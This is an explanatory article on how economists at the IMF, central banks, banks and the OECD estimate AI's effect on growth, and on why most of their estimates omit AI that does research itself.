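# How institutional forecasts of AI and growth leave out automated research

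## What is idea production, and why does it matter to a growth forecast?

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services an economy produces. Statisticians usually measure it as the change in real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of that output adjusted for inflation. Governments, central banks, commercial banks and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) all forecast growth because tax revenue, interest rates and the burden of debt depend on it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, they have also had to decide what to assume about artificial intelligence. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary, collects forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1% to 30% a year to growth over a decade. Part of this range reflects different assumptions about whether AI can do research.

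Idea production is the process by which research effort adds to the stock of ideas. A larger stock lets an economy produce more from the same people and machines. A forecaster can estimate how much cheaper AI will make existing work without considering this process, but the resulting growth forecast may be much lower than one that assumes AI also does research.

### Labour, capital and total factor productivity

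An economy can produce more because people work more, because they have more equipment, or because they get more out of the same work and equipment. Economists separate these sources by growth accounting, which starts from a simple approximation:

growth of output ≈ growth of A + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is capital's share of total costs, and A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Statisticians measure output, capital and labour, then calculate TFP growth as the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour doesn't account for.

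The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) has the figures for American private business outside farming in 2025.

| | Growth in 2025 | Approximate weight | Contribution to output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2.7% | 0.37 | 1.0 points |
| Labour | 1.1% | 0.63 | 0.7 points |
| TFP | 0.8% | – | 0.8 points |
| Output | 2.6% | – | – |

The weights are the ones that reproduce the Bureau's figure of 1.7% for capital and labour together. The contributions add up to slightly less than 2.6 because of rounding.

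Since TFP is a remainder, it includes more than ideas. The Bureau describes it as the joint effect of technological change, efficiency, returns to scale, the movement of resources between uses and other factors. TFP also omits some of the contribution of ideas. The Bureau counts research and development (R&D) as a capital asset, so a company's returns from its own research appear largely under capital, while the benefit to other companies appears in TFP. R&D supplied 0.7 percentage points of the 2.7% growth in capital input in 2024. Growth theorists use A more loosely, for the general level of technology.

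Capital contributed slightly more than TFP in 2025, but this section singles out TFP because adding capital brings diminishing returns. With α at 0.37, doubling every worker's equipment raises output per worker by about 29%. Doubling it again takes twice as much new equipment and adds another 29%, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines grows with the stock. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) give the general result that where capital and labour complement each other, adding capital alone eventually slows growth per person to zero.

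A rise in TFP increases output directly and makes further equipment worth buying. If capital then keeps pace with output, output per worker grows at the TFP growth rate divided by (1 − α). US business TFP grew by 0.9% a year from 1987 to 2025. By this formula, TFP growth accounts for about 1.4 points of the 2.0% annual growth in output per hour. A more skilled workforce accounts for most of the rest.

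The argument assumes that machines cannot take over most of what workers do. Trammell and Korinek show that if AI made capital a good enough substitute for labour, accumulating capital could sustain growth without new ideas.

### Why an idea differs from a machine

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) presents a theory of where growth in A comes from, based on the distinction between rival and nonrival goods. Only one firm at a time can use a rival good, such as a machine. Any number of firms can use a nonrival good, such as a design, at once, and after one firm has paid to create it, using it again costs nothing.

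Romer's example is a company that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte hard disk, then builds one factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 disks a year. To double production, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it does not need to design the disk again. If 20,000 hours of design had instead produced a 30-megabyte disk that the same factories and workers could make, doubling everything, including design time, would triple the total storage produced. In general, doubling the rival inputs, such as factories and workers, doubles output, and doubling the ideas as well more than doubles it.

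Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of this work, explains what it means for living standards. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet could do the same for any number of workers. Adding computers therefore raises income per person only if the number of computers *per worker* rises, which brings diminishing returns. For ideas, the total matters rather than the number per worker, because workers don't have to divide them up. A patent can restrict who uses an idea, so Romer treats ideas as "partially excludable". Even so, innovating firms keep only about 2% of the value they create, according to an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that Trammell and Korinek cite.

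This is why research has effects that another unit of capital does not. Economists use S for the total input to research from people, equipment or AI, adjusted for quality. They model growth in A as depending on S and on the ideas already found. In semi-endogenous growth theory, new ideas become harder to find as more are found, so S has to keep rising just to hold growth steady. Until now, that has required a growing number of human researchers. If AI could do their work, S could grow with the supply of computing power instead.

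### Drafting a contract and finding a battery chemistry

Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft a contract in four hours instead of ten. As other firms adopt the tool, output per worker rises and GDP grows a little faster. Once every firm has it, growth returns to its earlier rate, but GDP stays above its old path. Economists call this a level effect. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses one such forecast to project world output. A 7% gain over ten years becomes a gain of 0.68% a year, and from 2036 growth returns to its historical trend of 2.07%.

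A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. If the extra 0.68 percentage points continued for thirty years instead of ten, output would be about 22% above the old path instead of 7%, and the gap would keep widening.

A total gain over several years is easy to confuse with an annual growth rate. AI Frontiers compares an estimate by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years with a scenario by Anton Korinek in which GDP grows by 18% a year, and puts the difference at 25-fold. That figure comes from dividing an annual rate by a ten-year total. On an annual basis, the difference is more than 200-fold.

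Now suppose an AI system finds a battery chemistry that stores more energy in the same materials. Patents aside, every battery maker can use it, so the AI has produced an idea that adds to the stock. The contract tool is an idea too, but people found it, and the AI in the law firm is only applying it. A single chemistry would still give only a level effect, since the gain stops growing once all manufacturers have switched. For a lasting growth effect, AI would have to keep increasing research effort fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

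Whether it will do so is uncertain. AI Frontiers presents the sceptical case from history, which is that electricity and computers each made economies permanently richer, but growth then slowed again. The counterargument is that those technologies helped researchers but could not replace them, which matters only to the extent that AI can replace them.

AI R&D covers only research on AI software and computer hardware, so finding a battery chemistry is not AI R&D either. An AI system that improves the training of its successor is doing AI R&D. Its work affects batteries, medicines or farming only when somebody uses the better AI in those fields, and experiments there may still take as long as before. "Automated research" means research tasks that AI does in place of people, whether in AI development or in any other field.

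In the IMF staff note *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) list accelerated R&D as one way AI raises growth, alongside automating tasks and making workers more productive within tasks. They treat the automation of AI research separately because AI that improves AI could create a feedback loop. An economic model can include accelerated R&D without automated AI research, or the reverse.

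### Accelerating growth, explosive growth and singularities

Small differences in a growth rate compound into large differences in output. An economy that grows at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after 10 years (start = 100) | Output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 122 | 149 |
| 5% | 14 | 163 | 265 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 | 19,005 |

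All three rows show steady growth. Growth is *accelerating* only when its rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, defines explosive growth as a year in which the world's real output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison with the earlier peak excludes recoveries. If output fell from 100 to 70 in a disaster and climbed back to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 36% without meeting the definition.

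Explosive growth and accelerating growth can occur separately. Steady growth of 35% a year is explosive but does not accelerate. In one path in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, growth rises from 2.07% in 2026 to 18% in 2045. No modern economy has sustained acceleration on that scale, yet growth on this path never reaches the explosive threshold.

A finite-time singularity is an even stronger claim, in which a growth equation gives infinite output at a finite date. If the first doubling of output takes 20 years, the second 10, the third 5 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. Trammell and Korinek call this a Type II growth explosion. In their Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so a Type II result mainly shows that the equation must stop applying before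 the date it gives. AI Frontiers uses "economic singularity" more loosely, for growth that rises from 2% to 25% within ten years. That growth is accelerating but, by the 130% definition, not yet explosive.

Research is one of three routes to explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. Through research, AI could speed up technological progress. Investment could also multiply the number of AI workers, so that the effective workforce expands very fast even if technology stands still. Or firms could automate a large share of tasks within a short period, causing a surge in output that might be temporary. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they warn against confidence in that figure because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. A forecast without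 automated research could therefore still include very fast growth if it allowed AI to replace labour on a large enough scale.

### Forecasts, studies, scenarios and speeches

Institutions write about AI and growth in several kinds of document, and how much weight a number deserves depends on the kind it comes from.

A baseline forecast is what an institution expects to happen, given its assumptions. In October 2026 the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, assuming, among other things, that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resume by March and that the boom in AI demand moderates, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* quotes the IMF as saying it "remains to be seen" whether that demand will bring faster productivity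 growth in the long term. Other baselines do include a productivity gain. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects faster productivity growth as businesses adopt generative AI more widely, but that alone does not show whether any of the gain comes from research.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2026 replaced its normal baseline with a more conditional "reference forecast" because its economists could not settle on consistent assumptions about the war in the Middle East.

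In a model-based study, economists calculate the effects AI would have under stated equations and parameters. Acemoglu's 0.71% is one such result. An institution may publish such a study without using the result in its official forecast.

A scenario explores a possibility without predicting it. The World Bank (2026) presented an "illustrative scenario" in which AI-driven productivity gains significantly change the path of global growth, and described AI's actual impact as highly uncertain. The note by Barhoumi and colleagues reports on a workshop exercise with two five-year paths for the spread of AI. One of them is called the "baseline scenario", but it is not the IMF's baseline forecast, and the note carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the IMF's.

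Officials also give figures in speeches. In October 2025 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said the Fund expected AI to raise global productivity growth by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year, according to WAM's *IMF expects AI to be one of potential accelerators of global productivity* (2025). Such a range usefully summarizes what the Fund's staff think, but a reader cannot tell from it which equations produced either end.

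An institution can discuss AI-driven research at length in a staff note and still leave it out of the forecast that finance ministries use. To find what is missing, we have to check in each document whether AI can raise A by producing ideas or only by making existing work cheaper. We then have to calculate how much the forecast would change if the institution's economists added the research channel.

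## How do banks, central banks and the IMF calculate AI's effect on growth?

Economists at banks, central banks and the IMF mostly calculate AI's effect on growth in one of two ways. Some estimate how much cheaper AI will make today's work and add up the savings. Others assume a gain in productivity and use a model of the whole economy to estimate the effects on output, investment and prices. Acemoglu's calculation of the savings is the best known, and economists writing for the IMF and the European Central Bank (ECB) have since applied his method to Europe.

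### From a cheaper task to a richer economy

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a task-based model, in which people or machines perform each of the tasks that make up production. AI can take over a task or help a worker finish it sooner, and either way the task costs less. Acemoglu converts these savings into a gain for the whole economy with Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten:

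rise in TFP ≈ sum over all tasks of (the task's share of GDP × the proportional cost saving)

If contract drafting makes up 2% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 10%, TFP rises by 0.2%.

The formula leaves out the effects of lawyers moving to other work once they have time to spare, and of prices adjusting. These effects hardly matter for a small change, because firms in a competitive economy have already placed workers and machines where they are worth most. An hour of work is therefore worth about the same in one task as in another, so moving a few hours between tasks changes output very little.

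The theorem requires competitive markets, constant returns to scale and small changes. It also takes the cost saving as given, so an economist has to estimate it from other evidence. The formula does not show whether AI will speed up further savings.

### Acemoglu's calculation step by step

Acemoglu needs two numbers, the share of GDP in tasks that AI will affect within ten years and the average saving in those tasks. He builds each from two others:

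share of GDP affected = 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%

average cost saving = 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%

TFP gain over ten years = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

The 20% is the share of American wages paid for tasks exposed to AI. It comes from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks from a US database of occupations. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of its activities. He then treats this share of wages as a share of GDP.

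Exposed tasks are those AI could do, but firms will use it only where it is profitable. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the work exposed to computer vision. Acemoglu applies this figure to all exposed tasks, including writing and programming, because he had no equivalent estimate for other kinds of AI. He warns that this is "not an innocuous step".

The 27% is the average result of two experiments. Noy and Zhang gave white-collar workers short writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer service staff resolved problems 14% faster with an AI assistant. Acemoglu treats the increase in speed as a saving in labour cost. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so he multiplies this saving by labour's share of costs in the exposed industries, 0.535.

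An earlier version of the paper, from April 2024, gives 0.71% instead of 0.66%. Both versions use 20%, 23% and 27%, so the difference must come from labour's share. A result of 0.71% implies a share of about 0.57, close to the 0.576 Acemoglu reports for the whole economy. The published version uses the lower labour share of the industries where AI exposure is concentrated. *Economic Policy* published that version online in 2024 and in print in 2025, so later authors often cite it as Acemoglu (2025) while still quoting 0.7%.

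Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% depends heavily on its inputs. Adding a third experiment, in which programmers worked 55.8% faster with GitHub's Copilot, raises it to 0.89%. If firms could profitably use AI in every exposed task, the estimate would be 2.9%. Acemoglu thinks 0.66% is more likely too high than too low, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. When he allows for smaller savings in harder tasks, he gets 0.53%. But Noy and Zhang's experiment used GPT-3.5, and Copilot used a model derived from GPT-3. Both models are several generations old, so the savings may be larger now.

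GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest more. If capital grows in line with output, Acemoglu's TFP gains raise GDP by 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade. With a large investment boom, the increase is 1.4% to 1.56%.

The gains from cost savings of this kind are also limited. For part of his analysis, Acemoglu assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, which means that firms cannot easily use more of one task in place of another. On that assumption, even if the affected 4.6% of tasks became free, output would rise by only about 10% (1 / (1 − 0.046)² ≈ 1.10), because people and machines would still have to do all the other tasks.

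### Where research would have to enter

Acemoglu deliberately leaves research out. He acknowledges that AI could have "revolutionary effects by changing the process of science" and cites work on protein folding and new crystal structures. He excludes these effects because he considers large-scale advances unlikely within ten years, and because much of the debate is about automating work and helping workers do their jobs. He also leaves out new tasks and products. He thinks these could bring larger gains than doing existing tasks more cheaply, but that the AI industry is not prioritizing them.

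Two terms in Acemoglu's equations could capture AI's effect on research. B multiplies the combined output of all tasks, and A_K multiplies the productivity of capital in every task that machines perform. Acemoglu notes that both could change if AI significantly improved science and invention, but he holds them constant for ten years.

A change in B would affect growth much more than an equal saving in one group of tasks, because B applies to all production and so has a weight of 100% in Hulten's formula instead of 4.6%. A rise in B of only 0.66% over the decade would double Acemoglu's estimate. US business TFP has grown by 0.9% a year since 1987, so AI would only have to raise that rate by about 7%. Acemoglu's result therefore depends on his judgement about the next ten years of science at least as much as on his estimates of exposure and savings.

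The calculation does include research, as work that AI can make cheaper. The database of occupations includes scientists and engineers, and their wages count like anyone else's. If research makes up 3% of GDP and AI makes all of it 14.4% cheaper, Hulten's formula gives a TFP gain of 0.43%. That gain is the value of doing the same research with fewer resources.

A laboratory might instead keep all its staff and do more research. Other firms would benefit from the additional ideas in later years, but the calculation omits this benefit. Research's share of GDP is also a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Hulten's theorem measures value by market prices, but innovating firms keep only about 2% of the value they create, according to the Nordhaus estimate quoted earlier.

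### The same arithmetic with other inputs

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's framework in 2024 and reached a median estimate of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times his. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues explain in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025) that Aghion and Bunel assumed that AI affects 60% of tasks, that half of these are profitable to automate and that the saving in labour cost is 40%. Multiplying these three numbers gives 12%, and multiplying that by a labour share of about 0.57 gives 6.8%. Their full range runs from 0.7% to 12.4%, and none of the tenfold difference between their median and Acemoglu's estimate comes from research.

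Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate by comparing AI with earlier technologies. Cunningham's draft compilation of published estimates, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), gives their results as 0.8 points a year if AI resembles the digital wave in the United States and 1.3 points if it resembles electricity in Europe. A historical comparison includes the inventions that electricity or computers made possible, but people made those inventions, so it doesn't show what happens if the technology itself does research.

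Misch and colleagues applied Acemoglu's method to Europe in a 2025 IMF study. Their headline result was a gain of around 1% over five years. They started from nearly the same inputs as Acemoglu, with 19.9% of tasks exposed, 23% adoption and a 27% saving in labour cost. Using Acemoglu's adoption and savings figures with Europe's economic structure, they found a gain of 0.8% over five years, according to Cerutti and colleagues. Using each country's own adoption rate and exposure, they found 1.1%.

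Acemoglu spreads his gain of 0.66% over ten years, and Misch and colleagues spread theirs over five, which accounts for part of the difference between their annual gains. The formula doesn't include time, so the economist has to decide how long firms will take to reach 23% adoption, and halving that period doubles the annual gain.

According to Cunningham's summary of the study, Misch and colleagues stopped at five years because their framework does not capture AI's long-term transformational effects. That is a sensible response to a known gap, but it means that extending their estimate of 0.2 points a year to 2040 would be a mistake. The study covers other limits on the gain in more detail. For instance, it estimates that regulation could reduce Europe's gain by over 30% if it halved AI exposure in the tasks, occupations and sectors affected.

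Other economists have used similar arithmetic over longer periods. In a paper for the ECB's 2024 forum, Antonin Bergeaud had GPT-4 assess 16,937 tasks across 220 professions. He estimated that AI would raise euro-area productivity by 3.5% over ten years, then reduced this to 2.9% to allow for how ready each country is to use the technology. That is about 0.3 percentage points a year, which is large for an economy whose TFP grew by an average of 0.5% a year over the previous decade. But it is still a gain from cheaper tasks, calculated with Acemoglu's framework.

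The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects AI's effect as far as 2075. In its 2025 brief, Alex Arnon treated 40% of GDP as exposed to generative AI and used the same 23% from Svanberg and colleagues. He assumed that labour cost savings would grow from about 25% to 40% over the coming decades. With these inputs, AI makes GDP 1.5% higher in 2035, almost 3% higher in 2055 and 3.7% higher in 2075, and raises productivity by the same amounts. The last twenty years add less than one percentage point, as expected from a level effect. By Cunningham's account, the brief excludes better products, new products and new tasks. Much of the value of research comes in those forms, so the projection has no obvious way to include it.

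Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, allow for links between industries. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) assumed a 30% cost saving per task and included three effects: higher productivity in each sector, cheaper inputs for other sectors, and a loss as slow-growing sectors take up a larger share of the economy. They estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity (TFP) growth for a decade. None of the three effects includes gains from AI producing new ideas. A 2025 follow-up for the G7 countries used the same framework.

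Goldman Sachs published its estimate in March 2023, a year before Acemoglu's. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani judged which work activities in more than 900 occupations AI could perform, up to difficulty level 4 on a 7-point scale. They assumed that AI would probably replace workers in jobs where at least half of the tasks were exposed, and assist them where the share was between 10% and 49%. They estimated that AI could raise annual US labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points.

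That gain lasts for ten years after businesses adopt AI widely, and Briggs and Kodnani noted that earlier productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, so the estimate is not a forecast for 2023 to 2033. Cunningham also quotes a more recent Goldman calculation, in which AI adds about $4.5 trillion a year (in 2024 dollars) to US output. This calculation is explicitly about the level of productivity, which rises by 15% over roughly ten years, almost the same gain as in the 2023 estimate.

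The table compares the annual gains. Except for Acemoglu's, the figures come from Cunningham's compilation.

| Estimate | What rises | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, United States | TFP | 10 years | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton, United States | Productivity and GDP | To 2035 | 0.15 |
| Misch and colleagues, Europe | Productivity | 5 years | 0.2 |
| Bergeaud, euro area | TFP | 10 years | 0.3 |
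| OECD, United States | TFP | 10 years | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task-based median | TFP | 10 years | 0.7 |
| Goldman Sachs, United States | Labour productivity | 10 years after wide adoption | 1.5 |

Labour productivity usually rises by more than TFP, so Goldman's figure is not directly comparable with the TFP estimates. Even so, the estimates vary widely, almost entirely because forecasters disagree about how much existing work AI will make cheaper and how soon.

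### Assuming a gain and tracing its effects

A general equilibrium model represents households, firms and governments whose decisions affect one another through prices. Central banks use such models to study how a shock spreads through the economy. To study AI, their economists can enter a rise in TFP and calculate its effect on investment, wages, inflation and trade. The size of that rise is an assumption, so whether the forecast includes automated research depends on how the assumed figure was estimated.

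In Working Paper 1179 (2024) of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, Aldasoro and colleagues assumed that AI adds 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. That alone would raise productivity by about 16%, but Cunningham quotes a GDP increase of almost 30%, because investment grows and gains in one industry spread to others. Growth is fastest during the ten years in which AI directly raises total factor productivity.

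The BIS assumption of 1.5 points a year came from Goldman Sachs and from an essay by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, according to Cunningham. Goldman counted the gains from cheaper tasks. Baily and his co-authors also counted innovation, which they estimated would add one point to annual growth on top of an 18% gain from more productive workers. That 18% alone comes to about 1.7 points a year over a decade, so the BIS assumption is no higher than the essay's estimate without innovation.

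Goldman's 1.5 points refer to labour productivity after wide adoption, but the BIS economists applied 1.5 points to TFP over the next decade. If Goldman's figure already includes the effect of some additional equipment per worker, a model that then adds more investment counts part of that effect twice. The BIS result of almost 30% helps show how a large gain would spread, but it is not independent evidence for the gain itself.

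Cerutti and colleagues followed the same approach in IMF Working Paper 25/76, which does not necessarily represent the Fund's views. They used the Fund's Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal model, with the world divided into regions and each region's economy into three sectors. A region's rise in TFP depends on how exposed its jobs are to AI, how well prepared it is to adopt the technology and whether it has access to chips and data:

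TFP gain in a region = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure, relative to the benchmark country) × access

A region with the same exposure as the benchmark country but half the preparedness therefore gets half that country's gain, or a quarter if export restrictions also halve its access.

For the United States the assumed gain is 1.5% over ten years in a low scenario and 4.3% in a high one. World TFP then rises by 0.8% or 2.4%, and world GDP by 1.3% or nearly 4%. The United States gains most, with output rising in the high scenario by 5.6% according to the paper's introduction and 5.4% according to its results section. Low-income countries gain less, 2.7%, mainly because they are less prepared and more of their people work in farming and manual jobs.

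In the high scenario, world TFP rises by 1.8% in the first five years and by only another 0.6 percentage points in the next five. Growth slows because the scenario assumes that the gain comes from adopting AI, so less remains to be gained as adoption nears completion. If AI also added to research, its effect on TFP could keep growing after most firms had adopted it.

Cerutti and colleagues took their benchmark gains from simulations of the British economy by Cazzaniga and colleagues and by Rockall and colleagues, which gave 1.3% to 3.4% over ten years. They describe the gains in Rockall and colleagues' model as savings in labour cost, and mention no contribution from new ideas. In that model, AI displaces workers from tasks, and labour's share of income falls at the rate seen during earlier automation. Cerutti and colleagues note elsewhere that Aghion and Bunel discuss idea generation as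 a separate channel, but don't include it in their own scenarios.

The preparedness index in the IMF paper includes a country's innovation and its investment in research and development (R&D), because countries with more of them tend to adopt technology more easily. In the model, R&D therefore increases what a country gains from AI, but AI does not increase R&D.

### The IMF's official figures

Working Paper 25/76 implies that AI adds about 0.24 percentage points a year to world TFP growth in the high scenario and 0.08 in the low scenario. In October 2025, Georgieva gave a range of 0.1 to 0.8 points. Her lower figure is close to the paper's, but her upper figure is more than three times as high, so it must reflect other estimates or more optimistic inputs. The report of her speech does not specify which.

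The IMF's baseline forecast of October 2026 is separate from these figures and covers world growth in 2026 and 2027. Over so short a period, spending on data centres and chips can affect GDP well before AI changes productivity. The assumption about AI demand described earlier concerns this spending. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it for research. Leaving automated research out of a forecast for next year therefore matters much less than leaving it out of a projection to 2035 or 2075.

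### A calculation that includes research

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Charles Jones and three other economists, adds research to a task-based model and calculates AI's effects on the US economy up to 2030. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The model starts from familiar inputs: the share of tasks AI can affect, how widely firms use it, the gain per task and how far it replaces workers instead of assisting them. In the model, AI also increases research effort, which adds to the stock of ideas.

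Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In 2030, GDP is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. They compare the lowest scenario with the estimates by Acemoglu and the OECD, and the middle one with those by Goldman Sachs and by Aghion and Bunel. In the highest scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year.

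Research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in all three scenarios, which the economists call surprising. This is partly because the model covers AI's effects only on cognitive work, so experiments and other physical tasks continue to slow research down. More research effort also adds only a little to the growth of ideas each year, and four years is not long for those additions to build up. Nearly all of the 32% gain comes from AI doing existing work, so this is another example of very fast growth without much help from automated research.

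The finding is a serious argument for the simpler institutional models, at least for forecasts to 2030, because leaving research out of this model would give nearly the same GDP. The finding is a weaker guide to longer periods. Korinek and colleagues say that the model omits important feedback between research and automation, and that their estimate of the research effect is likely a lower bound. They also stop at 2030, largely because they do not model advances in robotics, which could remove some of the physical limits on research.

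## Do any of these institutions consider AI that does research?

Economists at the IMF, the World Bank and the US Federal Reserve have written that AI could speed up research, but in those discussions they do not calculate how much growth this would add.

An institution's economists can mention AI that does research, build a scenario around it, write an equation in which AI raises research effort (S) and S raises TFP, or let the result change their baseline forecast. A mention alone doesn't change the baseline, but it shows that the economists know about the channel. They may then have reasons for leaving it out of the forecast, and readers can check those reasons.

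### What economists at the IMF and the Federal Reserve write about research

The IMF staff note by Barhoumi and colleagues is the clearest evidence against claiming that every institution leaves out automated research. It reports on a two-day workshop that the IMF held in December 2025 with the University of Virginia's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, which Korinek heads. According to the note's summary, AI could restructure the world economy by automating tasks and by accelerating research and development. A shorter summary in the IMF's online bookstore keeps the claim about restructuring but omits both mechanisms, probably to save space, so someone who read only that version would not learn that IMF staff had considered research.

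In the note, Barhoumi and colleagues expect bottlenecks such as power supply, slow-moving organisations and work that must be done in person to limit the gains from both mechanisms. They expect growth to depend more on the share of tasks that AI automates than on its gains within each task.

Barhoumi and colleagues then turn to AI that does AI research, drawing on a 2026 manuscript by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. The feedback could be powerful, but they do not think an explosion is inevitable, because research has diminishing returns and somebody has to check that each result is valid. In semi-endogenous growth theory, AI-driven research can lead to bounded or explosive growth, depending on the strength of the feedback and the returns to scale. Barhoumi and colleagues summarize the theory fairly, but they do not estimate either of these or judge which outcome is likelier, so a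 forecaster could not take a number from their summary.

Economists at the Federal Reserve have gone into more detail. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask what kind of invention generative AI is. Two of the four authors work at the Federal Reserve Board and two at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. They compare AI with three older inventions:

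- The light bulb had only a level effect, complete once every workplace had one.
- The electric dynamo kept improving and led to other inventions, including new factory layouts, so its effect lasted longer. Economists call this a general-purpose technology.
- The compound microscope made research itself more productive. Baily and colleagues call this an "invention of a method of invention".

"Generative AI at the Crossroads" concludes that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. To support the comparison with the microscope, the paper notes that researchers can use generative AI to fill in missing parts of a telescope image, measure the sentiment in large bodies of text or draft a literature review. They can also test a "digital twin", a computer model of a physical system, in place of some laboratory work.

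They also look at who uses AI. Life, physical and social scientists hold 0.9% of jobs but account for an estimated 6.4% of prompts to Anthropic's Claude. Much of this use has little to do with discovery, since the tasks that Baily and colleagues link to scientific discovery make up only 0.9% of all prompts. The data measure how often scientists use AI, which is a poor guide to whether it helps them find more ideas.

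Early drafts of the paper cited a study by Toner-Rodgers, which reported that AI greatly accelerated the discovery of new materials. Baily and colleagues stopped relying on it after Toner-Rodgers's institution and prominent researchers questioned whether it was true. They write that credible evidence on AI's effect on research efficiency would be "a timely contribution". In *Generative AI*, a June 2026 follow-up, Baily, Byrne and colleagues nevertheless see "clear signs" that generative AI is an invention of this kind. They expect a sustained effect on productivity, but only after a long time.

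Baily and colleagues' argument is about AI that helps human researchers rather than automated research. They do discuss research agents, AI systems that attempt a whole project from the question to the written paper, but they say their conclusion holds whether or not these agents live up to expectations.

AI that helps researchers affects growth differently from AI that replaces them. In semi-endogenous theory, if AI doubles what each researcher achieves and then stops improving, it raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Baily and colleagues write that inventions like the microscope bring a sustained increase in productivity growth. On this theory, that is true only if the tools keep improving or researchers keep inventing new ones. AI that replaced researchers could sustain the increase without further improvement, as long as computing power kept growing.

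Baily and colleagues also set aside artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any work a person can. They argue that a technology can be feasible and still cost too much to use, and that a productivity forecast has to say when the technology will arrive, which experts have been bad at predicting. In 1960, for example, the economist Herbert Simon expected machines to be capable of every human function in organisations well before 1985. These are good reasons to leave such AI out of a baseline forecast, but weaker reasons not to calculate how it would affect growth if it arrived, since that calculation needs no date.

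Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr told business economists in New York in February 2026 that AI may become an "invention in the method of invention", as personal computers did (Barr 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*). He cited an estimate, based on evidence about individual tasks, that AI will add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. He said more efficient research could bring even greater benefits, though they may take time. He gave no figure for these benefits.

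In June 2025, Wynne and Derr, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, asked in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* whether AI could raise the growth rate of productivity as well as its level. They cite research by Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that researchers in many fields have become less productive as ideas have become harder to find. If AI made ideas easier to find, it could help reverse this. As evidence they mention the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for predicting protein structures with AI, Google's "AI co-scientist" and press reports about drug discovery. They describe such reports as anecdotal, and conclude only that AI could raise the level of productivity and "perhaps" its growth rate.

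### What the scenarios vary

Automated research would be easy to include in a scenario, but economists at these institutions have mostly varied other things, especially how capable AI becomes and how quickly firms adopt it.

On the second day of the IMF workshop, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts discussed two scenarios. Both use timelines from the heads of leading AI companies, which are much shorter than those in the median economic forecast. In both, AI matches human experts within five years, and by the early 2030s it can perform most cognitive and physical tasks. In "baseline diffusion", regulation, licensing rules and public distrust slow its adoption, and in 2027 investors begin to doubt the AI companies' projections. In "runaway diffusion", firms adopt AI with few restrictions, some operate with no employees, and robots produce more robots.

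Barhoumi and colleagues give no growth figures for either scenario. They report that AI is likely to raise productivity and output over the five years, more so under runaway diffusion. They attribute faster growth to higher productivity and the capital accumulation that goes with it. Their results do not discuss automated research, though it follows naturally from their assumptions, since AI that could do most cognitive and physical tasks could presumably do much of the work in a laboratory too. The robots that produce robots speed up growth through investment, not research. The only effect on innovation they report is that too much concentration among AI companies could dampen it.

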